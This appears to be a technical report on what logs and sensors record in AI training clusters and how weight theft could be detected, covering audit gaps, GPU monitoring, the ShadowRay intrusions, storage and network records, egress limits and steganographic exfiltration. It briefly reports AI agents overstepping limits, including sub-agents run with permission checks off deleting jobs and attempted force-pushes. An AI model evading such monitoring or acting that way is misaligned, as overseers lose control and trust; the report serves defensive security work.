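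Slurm can store a job's launch script and environment variables. It keeps the environment only if the administrator has set a flag for it, according to SchedMD's `sacct` manual. An administrator in the mailing-list thread *enabling job script archival* found that scripts took up little space because most users submit the same one repeatedly and Slurm stores a single copy. The environments varied so much that they made the database unmanageable, and the site deleted them. Even a stored script may show little about what a job ran, because it often consists of a few lines that start `train.py`, and somebody can change that file without changing the script.

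Linking a job to a particular GPU can also take extra work when several jobs share a node. In a 2019 SchedMD support ticket, *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, an administrator complained that `sacct` did not show which GPUs a job had received. His team saved that information separately at the start of every job.

### Interactive sessions

Engineers often open a shell inside a running container to find out why a job has stalled. In Kubernetes they usually do this with `kubectl exec`, which sends a request for `pods/exec`, a sub-resource of the pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an audit rule for pods does not match their sub-resources, so an audit policy that seems to cover pods may record none of these sessions.

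When the Kubernetes audit policy covers `exec` requests, the event includes the account, the pod, the time and the first command, typically `bash`. Kubernetes then turns the connection into a two-way stream of keystrokes and screen output. The four audit levels cover only the request and the reply, so even RequestResponse doesn't capture what the engineer types in the session. Slurm's job records similarly list an interactive job as a step named `bash` with a start and an end, without the commands typed in it.

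A process sensor on the node can recover part of an engineer's shell session, because each program started from the shell produces an event. Commands built into the shell and lines typed at a Python prompt do not start a program, so they produce no such event. If someone loaded a checkpoint in Python, changed a few weights and saved it, the process record would show one `python3` process that ran for ten minutes. A sensor that also records file events would show the checkpoint being opened and written.

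### New code in an old process

When a Python job starts, the operating system records the start of the Python interpreter. The interpreter reads the job's code as text from a file, a network connection or its own memory, translates it into simple instructions and runs them. The kernel handles the code as data. A sensor can record the file's name if the interpreter reads the code from disk, but there may be no event if the code arrives over a connection that is already open.

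Machine-learning systems routinely run new code in existing processes. Training programs load libraries while they run, and distributed frameworks send functions to workers that have been running for days. An alert for every piece of new code would therefore be useless.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring, advises its customers to watch for actions that a worker doesn't normally take. A process that converts datasets rarely needs to start a shell or a download tool, read cloud credentials or contact an unfamiliar address. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the injected code ran inside an existing worker, and Elastic notes that commands run this way can appear under a legitimate service account. Its rules will catch an intruder who starts a new program or uses a stolen credential, but there is much less for them to detect if the injected code uses only the worker's usual files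 and connections.

### GPU work without system calls

Yan and colleagues found that once a program has set up access to the GPU, it submits work through mapped memory without system calls. A sensor can therefore record that a process opened the GPU and mapped its registers, but then record little of its GPU work until the process exits.

NVIDIA designed the driver this way for speed, because every switch into the operating-system kernel takes time. Checking the mapped memory at intervals is a poor substitute for a system-call record because, as Yan and colleagues explain, the checks can miss submissions or catch a half-written command.

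*uGDS* (2026) applies the same idea to storage, with software that lets a program send commands directly to a solid-state drive, which can then exchange data with the GPU's memory. The operating-system kernel takes part in the privileged setup, but after that a read into a prepared buffer needs no system call, so a sensor that relies on system calls to detect file reads would miss it. The developers consider the design easy to debug because all the commands pass through one open-source program that can log them, but this is less reassuring for security because whoever controls the program also controls its log.

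### Tools that observe GPU calls

GPU work is easiest to observe in the CUDA library, which most programs use to reach NVIDIA GPUs. An eBPF probe on the library's launch function can record each GPU kernel a program starts. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) reports an overhead of 397 nanoseconds per call for a new type of probe, 26% faster than the standard type. For a training step that launches 10,000 GPU kernels, the total overhead is about 4 milliseconds, or 5 with the standard probe. Programs can also combine many GPU kernels into a CUDA graph and launch them with one call, which takes less time to record but gives less detail about the work.

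Other tools monitor code running on the GPU itself. gpu_ext, built by Zheng and colleagues, runs eBPF programs in the driver and also inserts them into GPU kernels. GPUs cannot easily recover from a faulty program, so gpu_ext first checks that the inserted code will finish and will not access forbidden memory. Its monitoring tools added 3% to 14% to running time in the developers' tests, compared with more than 80% for NVBit, an older tool that rewrites compiled GPU kernels. *Xtrace* (2026) also modifies compiled GPU kernels, adding probes that record timestamps as the kernels run. It argues that modern GPU kernels combine so many operations that ordinary counters can't separate them.

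All of these tools are for making programs faster. gpu_ext also needs a modified NVIDIA driver, which a cloud provider might hesitate to install across a fleet. Security products are at an earlier stage. At the SoCal Linux Expo in March 2026, a speaker building threat detection for GPUs called for tamper-evident records of every GPU operation. Such records would help attribute GPU work to a process, but would be less useful for judging whether the work is harmful, since authorised and unauthorised jobs can launch the same GPU kernels.

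### What sensors cost and what they lose

Operators have good reason to be careful about adding software to training nodes, since a delay on one node holds up the whole job. If each of n nodes has an independent probability p of a noticeable pause during a step, the probability that the whole job pauses is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 60 nodes and a 1% chance per node, 45% of steps are late.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each using at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how long each job would have taken if all its workers had kept pace, and found that 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than that. Many of the delays came from work being divided unevenly between workers, and others from Python's garbage collector, which briefly pauses different workers at different times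 to free unused memory. Faulty servers were not a major cause. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a similar problem in which the operating system interrupted training to clear out cached files from earlier jobs. The team solved it by emptying the cache before each run.

Security sensors also use processor time, often in bursts, though none of these delays came from one. Houssel and colleagues measured the extra processor time on a 24-core server while it handled 50,000 network connections, created 50,000 files or started 50,000 programs. An eBPF program on the security hooks added 0.89% for connections, 1.13% for program starts and 7.27% for files. Limiting the sensor to selected containers reduced this overhead. When two containers were running and only one was of interest, recording program starts added 0.45% if the operating-system kernel ignored the other container from the outset, and 1.66% if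 the sensor recorded both and discarded half the events later.

The percentage slowdown of a single file operation can overstate how much file monitoring slows a whole program. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a check added 240 nanoseconds each time a program opened and closed a file. That is 18.2% of the operation, but a web server with a policy loaded lost only 5.5% of its throughput. A data loader that opens 1,000 files in a training step would lose about a quarter of a millisecond. The average slowdown is probably tolerable on a training node, and the greater danger is an agent that runs at irregular times to compress and send its logs. An operator can reserve a few processor cores for such agents. How much a sensor slows a large training job remains uncertain, because these studies tested sensors on single machines.

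Sensors can also fall behind and lose events. Houssel and colleagues tested five systems that record how programs, files and connections affect one another. The four that assemble events into a graph lost 90% to 100% of the expected events in most tests. One of these, SPADE, which relies on auditd, lost 91% to 99% while adding 13.4% to processor time in the program-start test. The fifth system, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events and lost none, although it monitored 81 system calls. These were stress tests with default settings, and a node in the middle of training produces far fewer events. But an intrusion or a job start can produce a burst of events, which is when missing events matter most to the security team.

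An event that arrives may still record the wrong arguments. For 282 of Linux's 407 system calls (69%), the program passes at least one argument as an address in its own memory, and the program can change the contents of that memory after the sensor has read them. Sensors on the security hooks resist this much better because they run after the kernel has copied the arguments.

### The hijacked Ray clusters

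Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and many AI developers use it for training and serving. Its developers designed it for closed networks, so its job interface accepted commands without a login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed that since late 2023 attackers had been using this interface to run commands on clusters exposed to the internet. The missing login is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute the entry because they regard the behaviour as part of the design and expect users to isolate their clusters.

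*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025, which may have begun in September 2024. GitLab removed the account that distributed the attackers' software on 5 November. The attackers moved to GitHub within days, lost that repository on 17 November and opened another within two hours. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its report on 18 November. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The larger figure includes decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

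The attackers mainly took computing power to mine cryptocurrency. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took database passwords from job settings and configuration files, and used some machines to attack other websites. On one server, Oligo found a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers could have stolen models, which is not evidence that they did. They also claim that the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because it implies compression of more than 4,000 to one.

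Ray's own job history was the most revealing record. It contained the commands the attackers had submitted, and its logs included the output and error messages. It also showed reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine opens to give an attacker a command line. One stayed open for 22 hours. On another machine, Ray's dashboard reported 0% GPU utilization while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use. An idle inference server can produce the same readings, so they became suspicious only alongside the process list, which included a mining program.

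A company that monitored only its orchestrator could have missed all of this. When Ray runs inside Kubernetes, the audit log records the creation of the Ray pods, perhaps weeks earlier, but not the jobs later submitted to Ray. If Ray runs under Slurm, Slurm's records would similarly show one long job. A process sensor would have had more to record, because the attackers' jobs started shells, download tools and miners on the nodes. Oligo, which sells a sensor of this kind, worked largely from exposed dashboards, and its report does not establish whether any victim's own monitoring raised an alert.

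Because there was no login, Ray's history also could not show which account had sent a job, only when the job arrived and what it ran. The dashboard was open to the internet, so the attackers could read the same error messages as the owners, and they used them to correct commands that had failed.

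## Access records for weights, data and credentials

Storage that holds model weights normally requires a login, unlike Ray's job interface, and the services that check the login can record which account opened which file. These records come from several systems, and cloud providers leave logging off by default for some of the most useful ones.

### Logins and permissions

An identity provider is the service that checks a person's password and second factor and then issues a token, a temporary credential that other systems accept. Its log usually records the account, time, device, network address and outcome of each login. Someone who steals a token can use it without logging in, so the identity provider may record nothing unusual. The first sign is then likely to be a request from an unfamiliar address in another service's log.

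A training job reads its data through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts usually have no second authentication factor, because nobody may be there to confirm a login when the job restarts.

Cloud providers also log administrative changes, such as a new account or a new permission on a storage bucket. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* says these logs are on by default and customers cannot disable them. An intruder who gives an outside account permission to read a bucket of checkpoints therefore leaves a record of that change, even if the later reads are not logged.

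### Reads of stored files

Reads are far more numerous than administrative changes, and cloud providers often don't log them by default. CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service AWS, does not record reads, writes or deletions of stored files unless a customer turns this on, and AWS's *Logging data events with CloudTrail* says that these records cost extra. Google turns its equivalent logs off by default for every service except its BigQuery database because of their volume, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. With these defaults, an intruder could download every checkpoint a company owns without the audit log recording the reads.

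Weights account for little of that volume, because a data loader may read millions of small files a day, while a checkpoint often consists of a few thousand large ones. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log these events for buckets with sensitive data, and they can choose to log reads, writes or both for each bucket. A company could log everything on its checkpoint bucket but only writes on a large dataset bucket. It would then have a record of anyone overwriting a training file, but not of anyone copying the dataset.

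Google Cloud also writes no audit log for resources open to everyone, or to anyone with a Google account. If an engineer accidentally makes a checkpoint bucket public, turning on read logs will not record who reads it. The permission change is logged as an administrative event, so an alert on that change may be the only warning.

None of this covers the cluster's own shared storage, where most checkpoints are first saved. The best record of a read there is often the file event from a process sensor on the node, if the operator has installed one.

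### Keys, secrets and registries

Encryption can provide a second record of file reads. A storage service typically encrypts each file with a data key, then has a separate key service encrypt the data key. To open the file, the storage service must send the data key to the key service for decryption, and the key service can log the request and the account behind it. If nobody logged the reads, this log may still show that someone opened checkpoints on a particular night. It is a rough substitute because storage services often reuse keys to make fewer calls to the key service, so a single decryption can precede thousands of reads.

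A secret store holds the passwords and keys that programs need, and its log can show which account fetched which secret. After an intrusion, the log helps investigators list the credentials the intruder may have. But many programs fetch a secret once, when they start, and keep it in an environment variable. Anyone with a shell in the container can read it there without adding an entry to the secret store's log.

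Registries keep the history of code, datasets and models. In Git, the usual system for code, each commit lists an author, but Git accepts whatever name the user has configured. The hosting service's log is better evidence because it records which account uploaded the commit. A model registry can record who uploaded a version, which job produced it and who approved it for serving.

Registry histories record mostly changes and few reads, and users with enough rights can sometimes rewrite these histories. A force-push can remove earlier commits from a repository branch's history. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) says that the model very rarely takes actions such as trying to force-push changes to a repository's main branch.

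### From the training job to the serving fleet

The table follows one checkpoint from a hypothetical job, run12, until customers can use the model. In this example, the company has turned on the optional logs.

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| The training job writes the checkpoint to shared storage | Scheduler's job record, file events from a sensor on each node |
| A scheduled task copies the checkpoint to a bucket | Write events, requests to the key service |
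| An evaluation job loads the weights to test them | Job record, read events, decryptions |
| A conversion program drops the optimizer's state and saves the weights in the serving format | Read events for the old files, write events for the new ones |
| An engineer registers the new files and a colleague approves them | Registry entries with both accounts |
| An engineer changes the serving configuration | Code commit, control-plane event |
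| Each serving machine fetches a credential and loads the weights | Secret-store reads, read events, decryptions |
| The inference engine answers requests | No further file access |

At least five accounts handle the checkpoint along the way, so investigators need the file's name or its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) to connect the steps. The conversion produces files with new names and hashes, and often only the conversion program's own log connects them to the original.

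The process also leaves one copy on shared storage, two in buckets and perhaps one on the disk of every serving machine. Reading the copy on a serving machine's disk creates no event in the buckets' access records. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that weights are files a company must decrypt and deploy to use. Locking them away is therefore impractical while the model is in service.

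### A restart and a theft

Suppose run12 trains a model with 379 billion weights on 1,000 nodes. For each weight, the checkpoint holds a two-byte working copy, a four-byte precise copy and two four-byte running averages for the optimizer, so its size is

379 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes ≈ 5.3 TB

Each node saves two files, one with its part of the working weights (758 MB) and one with the rest (4.5 GB). At 03:02 a node fails, a spare takes over, and the job restarts from the checkpoint. Every node then reads its own two files. This is a shortened CloudTrail event for one of the 2,000 reads, with invented values:

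```
{ "eventTime": "2026-10-06T03:02:11Z", "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": { "arn": "...assumed-role/train-run12/gpu-0417" },
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.20.6.161",
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "checkpoints",
    "key": "run12/step-48250/weights-0417" },
  "additionalEventData": { "bytesTransferredOut": 758000000 } }
```

Later that night, a thief who has stolen node 417's credential starts downloading the same checkpoint:

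```
{ "eventTime": "2026-10-06T03:40:52Z", "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": { "arn": "...assumed-role/train-run12/gpu-0417" },
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.58",
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "checkpoints",
    "key": "run12/step-48250/weights-0001" },
  "additionalEventData": { "bytesTransferredOut": 758000000 } }
```

Both reads succeed under the same identity and return the same number of bytes. Their differences are easier to see across the whole set of events.

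| | Restart | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,000 sessions, one per node | One session |
| Source | 1,000 addresses inside the cluster | One address outside it |
| Time | About 27 seconds at 200 GB per second, just after the scheduler restarts the job | About 10 minutes at 1.25 GB per second, with no job start |
| Completeness | Each node reads only its own two files | One client reads all 1,000 weight files and skips the optimizer's |
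| Destination | Nodes assigned to run12 | A machine with no job |

Investigators infer a file's destination from the request's source address, because the storage service sends the file to the machine that requested it. If that machine passes the file on, the storage log does not record the second transfer, and investigators have to look for it in network records.

A careful thief can remove some of these differences by working from inside node 417 just after a real restart, so that the identity, address and time all match a normal read. The set of files would still be wrong, because node 417 has no reason to read the other nodes' weights. Checking whether one address has read all the weights is therefore the most useful test for a training credential, but it fails for other kinds of work. An evaluation job, like the thief, normally reads all the weights from one address and skips the optimizer's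 state.

### When workloads share a credential

Many teams use the same long-lived key for training, evaluation, conversion and backup because it is easier. Every event then has the same identity field, and almost any set of files looks normal because one of the programs reads it regularly. If the cluster also reaches storage through a gateway that replaces each node's address with its own, a training restart appears as one account at one address reading, for example, 2,000 files. Theft from inside the cluster would leave much the same record. Investigators would have only the timing of the reads and the absence of optimizer files, which a restart would normally read, and a real evaluation job could explain both.

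Shared keys also make it harder to respond to a suspected theft. Cancelling the key stops the thief, but it also stops the training run and the backups, so a team that is unsure about an alert has a strong reason to wait. Giving each job its own short-lived credential solves most of this problem, because the team can identify the job from the log and cancel its credential without affecting the others.

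The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises a longer document by the company, reports that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key for Anthropic's models. They could access one of the models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but did not reach any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that detecting the access was harder than stopping it.

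AI agents complicate attribution further because they often work with an employee's credentials. The same blog post describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the company's monitoring did not cover these agents. An access log could have tied the deletions to an account, but it could not have shown whether the employee or the agent chose which jobs to delete, or why.

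### Fewer readers and a second approver

Concern about stolen weights led to a widely used 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report lists 38 ways to attack and five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. One of the report's nine categories of attack is the use of existing credentials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. The report recommends keeping the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them.

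Both steps also make the logs easier to interpret. If 300 engineers can open checkpoints and each does so twice a week, a security team has 600 reads a week to explain. With six engineers there are only 12, few enough to ask about each one. Similarly, if the evaluation account can read only finished checkpoints, an attempt to open anything else produces a refusal, which is much easier to investigate than one more successful read. These benefits don't extend to copies outside the main storage, and a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

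Two-person approval adds a record of purpose. An engineer requests access to particular weights, a colleague approves, and the system logs both names and the period of access. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a service called AccessManager that requires several people to approve access to storage containing weights. The permission expires unless renewed. If a colleague approves access from 14:00 to 18:00 and the log shows the engineer reading weights at 22:00, something has bypassed the approval system.

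Two-person approval works only if the second person thinks about the request. Anthropic found that employees reviewing its coding agent's commands were easy to mislead, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may take more care, but they could also start approving out of habit. Two-person approval also does little to prevent misuse of service accounts, because nobody can approve 1,000 reads by hand each time a node fails. A stolen training credential therefore works without a second person's approval.

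Developers now publish brief descriptions of controls like these. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from Anthropic, mentions more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists ten of the most notable. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, only approved devices can authenticate to systems with weights, and the company rejects any operation on sensitive resources that comes from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. It also collects logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies. In the example above, the network rule would have blocked the thief's first download.

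OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to encryption, approval by several people and "detailed logging" for unreleased weights. For access through interfaces, it says only that OpenAI "may" log the granting of access. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was reducing permanent privileges and improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. The company also added encrypted checkpoints for its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

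These descriptions do not specify which reads the companies log or how long they keep the records. Anthropic's August list has the same ten controls, but the company redacted caveats on six of them, and outsiders cannot tell which. The published documents are reasonable evidence of what the companies consider good practice, but weak evidence of how completely they follow it.

### After a permitted read

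An access record doesn't cover what happens after the storage service delivers the file. Suppose an engineer with approval opens a checkpoint at 15:00 from a company machine to test it, and the identity, source, time and set of files are all as expected. The engineer may run the test and delete the copy, keep it, or change some weights and save the result under another name. The read event is the same in each case. If the engineer's account can also overwrite the original checkpoint, replacing it with the altered version appears in the log as an ordinary write.

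Anthropic does not claim to protect against "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Their reads look the most normal in access records. Anthropic also does not claim to protect against states with advanced attack methods. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, no leading developer can yet protect its weights against these states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) begins to set out what such protection would require.

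Some copying may not appear in the customer's logs. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the company whose computers hold them. A cloud provider's employee with access to the underlying machines might be able to copy weights without using the interfaces that produce the customer's audit log. The post does not claim that anyone has done this.

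Valuable knowledge can also leak without a file transfer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier report's approach to methods for improving models, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

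## Network records and the detection of weight theft

An access log records the delivery of a file but not where the file goes next. A thief must usually send the weights over a network, where switches, firewalls and gateways can record how much data moved, when, and between which addresses. Model weights are far larger than the passwords and documents that most intruders steal, so the volume of traffic may reveal a theft even when the file access looked normal.

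### Four networks

A training cluster has networks for computation (the GPU fabric), storage and management. It also has an internet edge, the gateways and firewalls that carry traffic to and from the internet.

| Network | Normal traffic | Usual records | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU fabric | Gradients and activations | Data and error counters for each port | The program and usually the destination |
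| Storage | Training data and checkpoints | Port counters, the storage servers' own logs | What the receiving machine does with a file |
| Management | Logins, job control, logs | Flow and DNS logs | Commands inside encrypted sessions |
| Internet edge | Replies to customers, software downloads, backups | Flow, proxy and firewall logs | Encrypted content |

NVIDIA has a separate monitoring tool for each type of network: UFM for InfiniBand, NetQ for Ethernet, and DCGM for NVLink inside a node. Operators use port counters mainly to find faults. NVIDIA gives the example of a training job that runs slowly for six hours before engineers trace the problem to one deteriorating InfiniBand link.

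These counters are much less useful for finding a theft. A 400 Gbit/s port that is busy half the time sends about 2.2 petabytes a day, so copying a 1 TB model through it would add only about 0.05% to the day's traffic, and the counter would not show where the copy went. The GPU fabric normally ends inside the cluster, so a thief who copies weights across it still needs a machine with a route to the internet. This makes the internet edge the best place to look.

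### Flow, DNS and proxy logs

A flow log summarises the traffic between two addresses over a period. This simplified record, with invented values, describes ten minutes of a transfer at 10 Mbit/s:

```
start=2026-10-06T03:40:00Z  end=2026-10-06T03:50:00Z
src=10.20.6.161  dst=203.0.113.58  dst_port=443  protocol=TCP
packets=500000  bytes=750000000  action=ACCEPT
```

A flow record can show that one machine sent 750 MB to an outside address, but not which program sent it or what the data contained. A record collected outside the network's gateway may not identify the machine either, because many gateways replace internal addresses with a shared one.

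DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and its log records which machine looked up which name. An unfamiliar name can be an early warning, but a thief who already has the numerical address doesn't need to look it up. A proxy makes web requests on behalf of other machines. Its log usually includes the destination's name and the amount of data sent, and can include the full request if the proxy decrypts the traffic.

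The thefts an operator can find depend on how long it keeps these records. NVIDIA recommends keeping telemetry in fast storage for one to two weeks and in an archive for months to years. A search of the fast storage alone would miss most of a transfer that took three months.

### Why RDMA bypasses the host's defences

In an ordinary transfer, a program gives its data to the operating-system kernel, which splits it into packets and passes them to the network card. Firewalls and packet-capture tools on the server work at this stage.

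With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a program first registers part of its memory with the network card through the kernel. It can then put requests in a queue that the card reads directly. The card fetches the data, builds the packets and sends them, and the card at the other end writes the data into the receiving machine's memory. The kernel handles none of these packets, so its firewall rules don't apply and an ordinary capture tool records none of them. Some cards can also read GPU memory, so weights can leave a GPU without passing through the server's main memory.

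A process sensor can record that a program opened the network card and registered memory, but every large training job does this. InfiniBand lets administrators divide the fabric into partitions that cannot exchange data. Partitions limit where a thief can copy weights, but they do not record the transfers they allow.

Some network cards have their own processor and operating system, and can filter and count traffic independently of the server. Like the BMC's records, theirs are valuable because an intruder who takes over the server does not automatically control the card. However, the operator has to set up this logging and protect the card's management interface.

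### Sampling on fast links

A 400 Gbit/s link can carry 50 GB per second, or about 33 million packets of 1,500 bytes. Storing all the traffic on one busy link would take 4.3 petabytes a day. Switches therefore often copy only the beginning of a sample of packets, such as one in every 10,000.

If a switch samples one packet in N at random, the chance that it misses a transfer of n packets completely is

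P(miss) = (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

Packet sampling is good enough to detect a bulk theft but poor at detecting the intrusion that led to it. A switch that samples 1 in 10,000 packets would record about 67,000 of the roughly 667 million packets in a 1 TB transfer, enough to estimate its size to within 1%. If an intruder's command session had only 200 packets, there is a 98% chance that the switch would sample none of them.

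### What encryption leaves visible

Almost all traffic to the internet is encrypted, but an observer can still see the addresses at both ends, the timing and amount of data, and often the name of the destination, which many programs send unencrypted when they connect. Encryption adds little to a file's size, so 1 TB of weights is still about 1 TB when encrypted.

In network records, encrypted weights look the same as an encrypted backup of equal size. A proxy that decrypts traffic helps only against thieves who don't encrypt the file themselves before sending it.

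### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy S bytes at R bits per second is

t = 8S/R

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. The figures in the table are for a thief who uses the full rate without interruption, and they exclude packet headers and retransmissions.

| Route | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One port of the GPU fabric | 400 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |
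| Ordinary internet connection | 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Slow transfer | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| All text from a service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes per token | 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |

A thief can shorten these times by rounding each weight to four bits, which halves the file and usually makes the model only slightly worse. In the last row, the thief would have to replace every reply with stolen data, which customers would notice immediately. The row is still a useful comparison because it shows that even a very busy text service needs three days to send as many bytes as its model contains.

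### Volume alarms and egress caps

A volume alarm warns the security team when outgoing traffic exceeds a threshold. An egress cap limits the rate, so it slows a theft even if nobody notices it. Either should work well against a thief who copies the whole model at 1 Gbit/s from a network that normally sends 32 Mbit/s of text.

Whether the operator limits outgoing data per machine or in total makes a big difference. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, each server has to send only 100 MB, which takes 80 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. None of the servers looks very unusual, but together they send 100 Gbit/s. A limit on the total would stop this attack, provided it covers all destinations, since the thief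 can send the pieces to thousands of different addresses.

Slow theft is harder to prevent. To make the theft of 1 TB take at least 30 days, the operator would have to keep unexplained traffic below 3.1 Mbit/s. That is about 10% of the example service's text output, and customer demand probably varies by much more than that in a normal day. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting months or years may not be worthwhile, because the model could be out of date by the end. Their argument depends on how quickly newer models replace the stolen one, and it doesn't apply if the thief wants only a password or a short piece of code.

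A data-transfer cap low enough to delay a thief would also delay legitimate transfers of whole models, such as the K2 Team's copies of its checkpoints to cloud storage. The operator therefore needs an exception for these transfers, which a thief may be able to use.

A thief who uses a stolen credential to download a checkpoint directly from cloud storage bypasses the cluster's network. The cluster's flow logs would not record the download, and its egress cap would not slow it. The main defences would then be the storage service's records and network rules.

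### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights. The weights are large, so copying them out quickly would use unusual bandwidth. That would trigger an alert, and security systems could then block the traffic. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that it would probably detect a thief before the copying finished, even if the thief had broken into much of its network.

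The full report that accompanied the announcement calls the limits a "more unique, experimental control". It also mentions that setting them had the side benefit of making Anthropic work out what data was leaving its systems and why. The report raises the possibility of one day moving weights to air-gapped networks, which are not connected to any outside network.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claims only that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still includes them among the company's main controls. According to that report, Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested in weights because it is tightening customer checks and making it harder to copy a model's abilities through its normal interface.

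Anthropic's descriptions of its bandwidth limits do not include a figure in bits per second, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. By the end of August 2026, the company had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under this policy, often called default-deny, an outbound connection works only if someone has approved it.

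Default-deny is a well-supported precaution against intrusion in general. The essay *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports its author's analysis of 70 breaches, which found that default-deny, hardware-backed logins and strict limits on which programs can run could together have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. This figure is one person's judgement after the fact, and it does not separate the effect of default-deny from that of the other two measures.

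### Approved intermediaries

Even a default-deny network needs some exceptions. Training jobs install software packages, and many organisations provide these through a mirror, a local server that keeps copies of public packages. If a node requests a package the mirror doesn't have, the mirror may fetch it from the internet over a connection the node could not have made itself. The firewall checks only the node's connection to the mirror, which it allows, and the flow log records an ordinary internal connection.

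Even a failed request can carry data out this way. An intruder could encode 200 bytes in the name of a non-existent package, and the mirror might pass that name to an outside server the intruder controls. Sending a terabyte would take five billion such requests, so this is a poor way to steal weights, but it would work for a password. If the mirror has a security flaw, the intruder may take it over and use its internet access directly. A package mirror was involved in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

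Caches and shared cloud services create similar gaps. A rule that allows connections to a cloud provider's storage service may allow uploads to any customer's bucket, including the thief's, because different customers' buckets can share the same address. Anthropic's May 2025 report lists the exploitation of third-party services among the ways attackers might take data out. Cloud policies that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, which are included in Anthropic's February 2026 list of controls, partly address this problem because they check the storage account as well as the address.

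For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now advises outside evaluators to allow only one connection from the sandbox, to the API of the model they are testing, and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox so that an agent cannot take them and use them elsewhere. An agent could still send data out through the API, and this traffic would look like ordinary use in a flow log.

It is probably safest to give an intermediary no internet access. A mirror that holds a fixed set of packages, copied in on a schedule, cannot fetch anything for an intruder. But engineers then have to wait for new packages, and many organisations will prefer a less secure mirror with internet access to avoid that inconvenience.

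### Data hidden in replies

A serving system cannot close the outgoing connection that carries replies to its customers. An attacker who controls an inference server can hide data in those replies, a technique called steganography. For example, when "big" and "large" would fit equally well, the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer can recover the data from it.

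Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by repeating some of the work on a trusted machine. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one with the help of pseudo-random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should nearly always pick the same token again. The check has three steps:

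1. The gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and processes each prompt and reply together. It then works out which token an honest server would have chosen at each position.
3. The security team investigates replies that differ too much from the expected ones.

The second step takes fairly little compute because it needs only the prefill phase, which typically processes tokens three to ten times faster than decoding. The team also doesn't have to check every reply. In one of the researchers' examples, a service sends 1 TB of text a day as 500 million replies of 2 KB each. If 1% of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 0.02% of the day's replies would include about 1,000 with hidden data.

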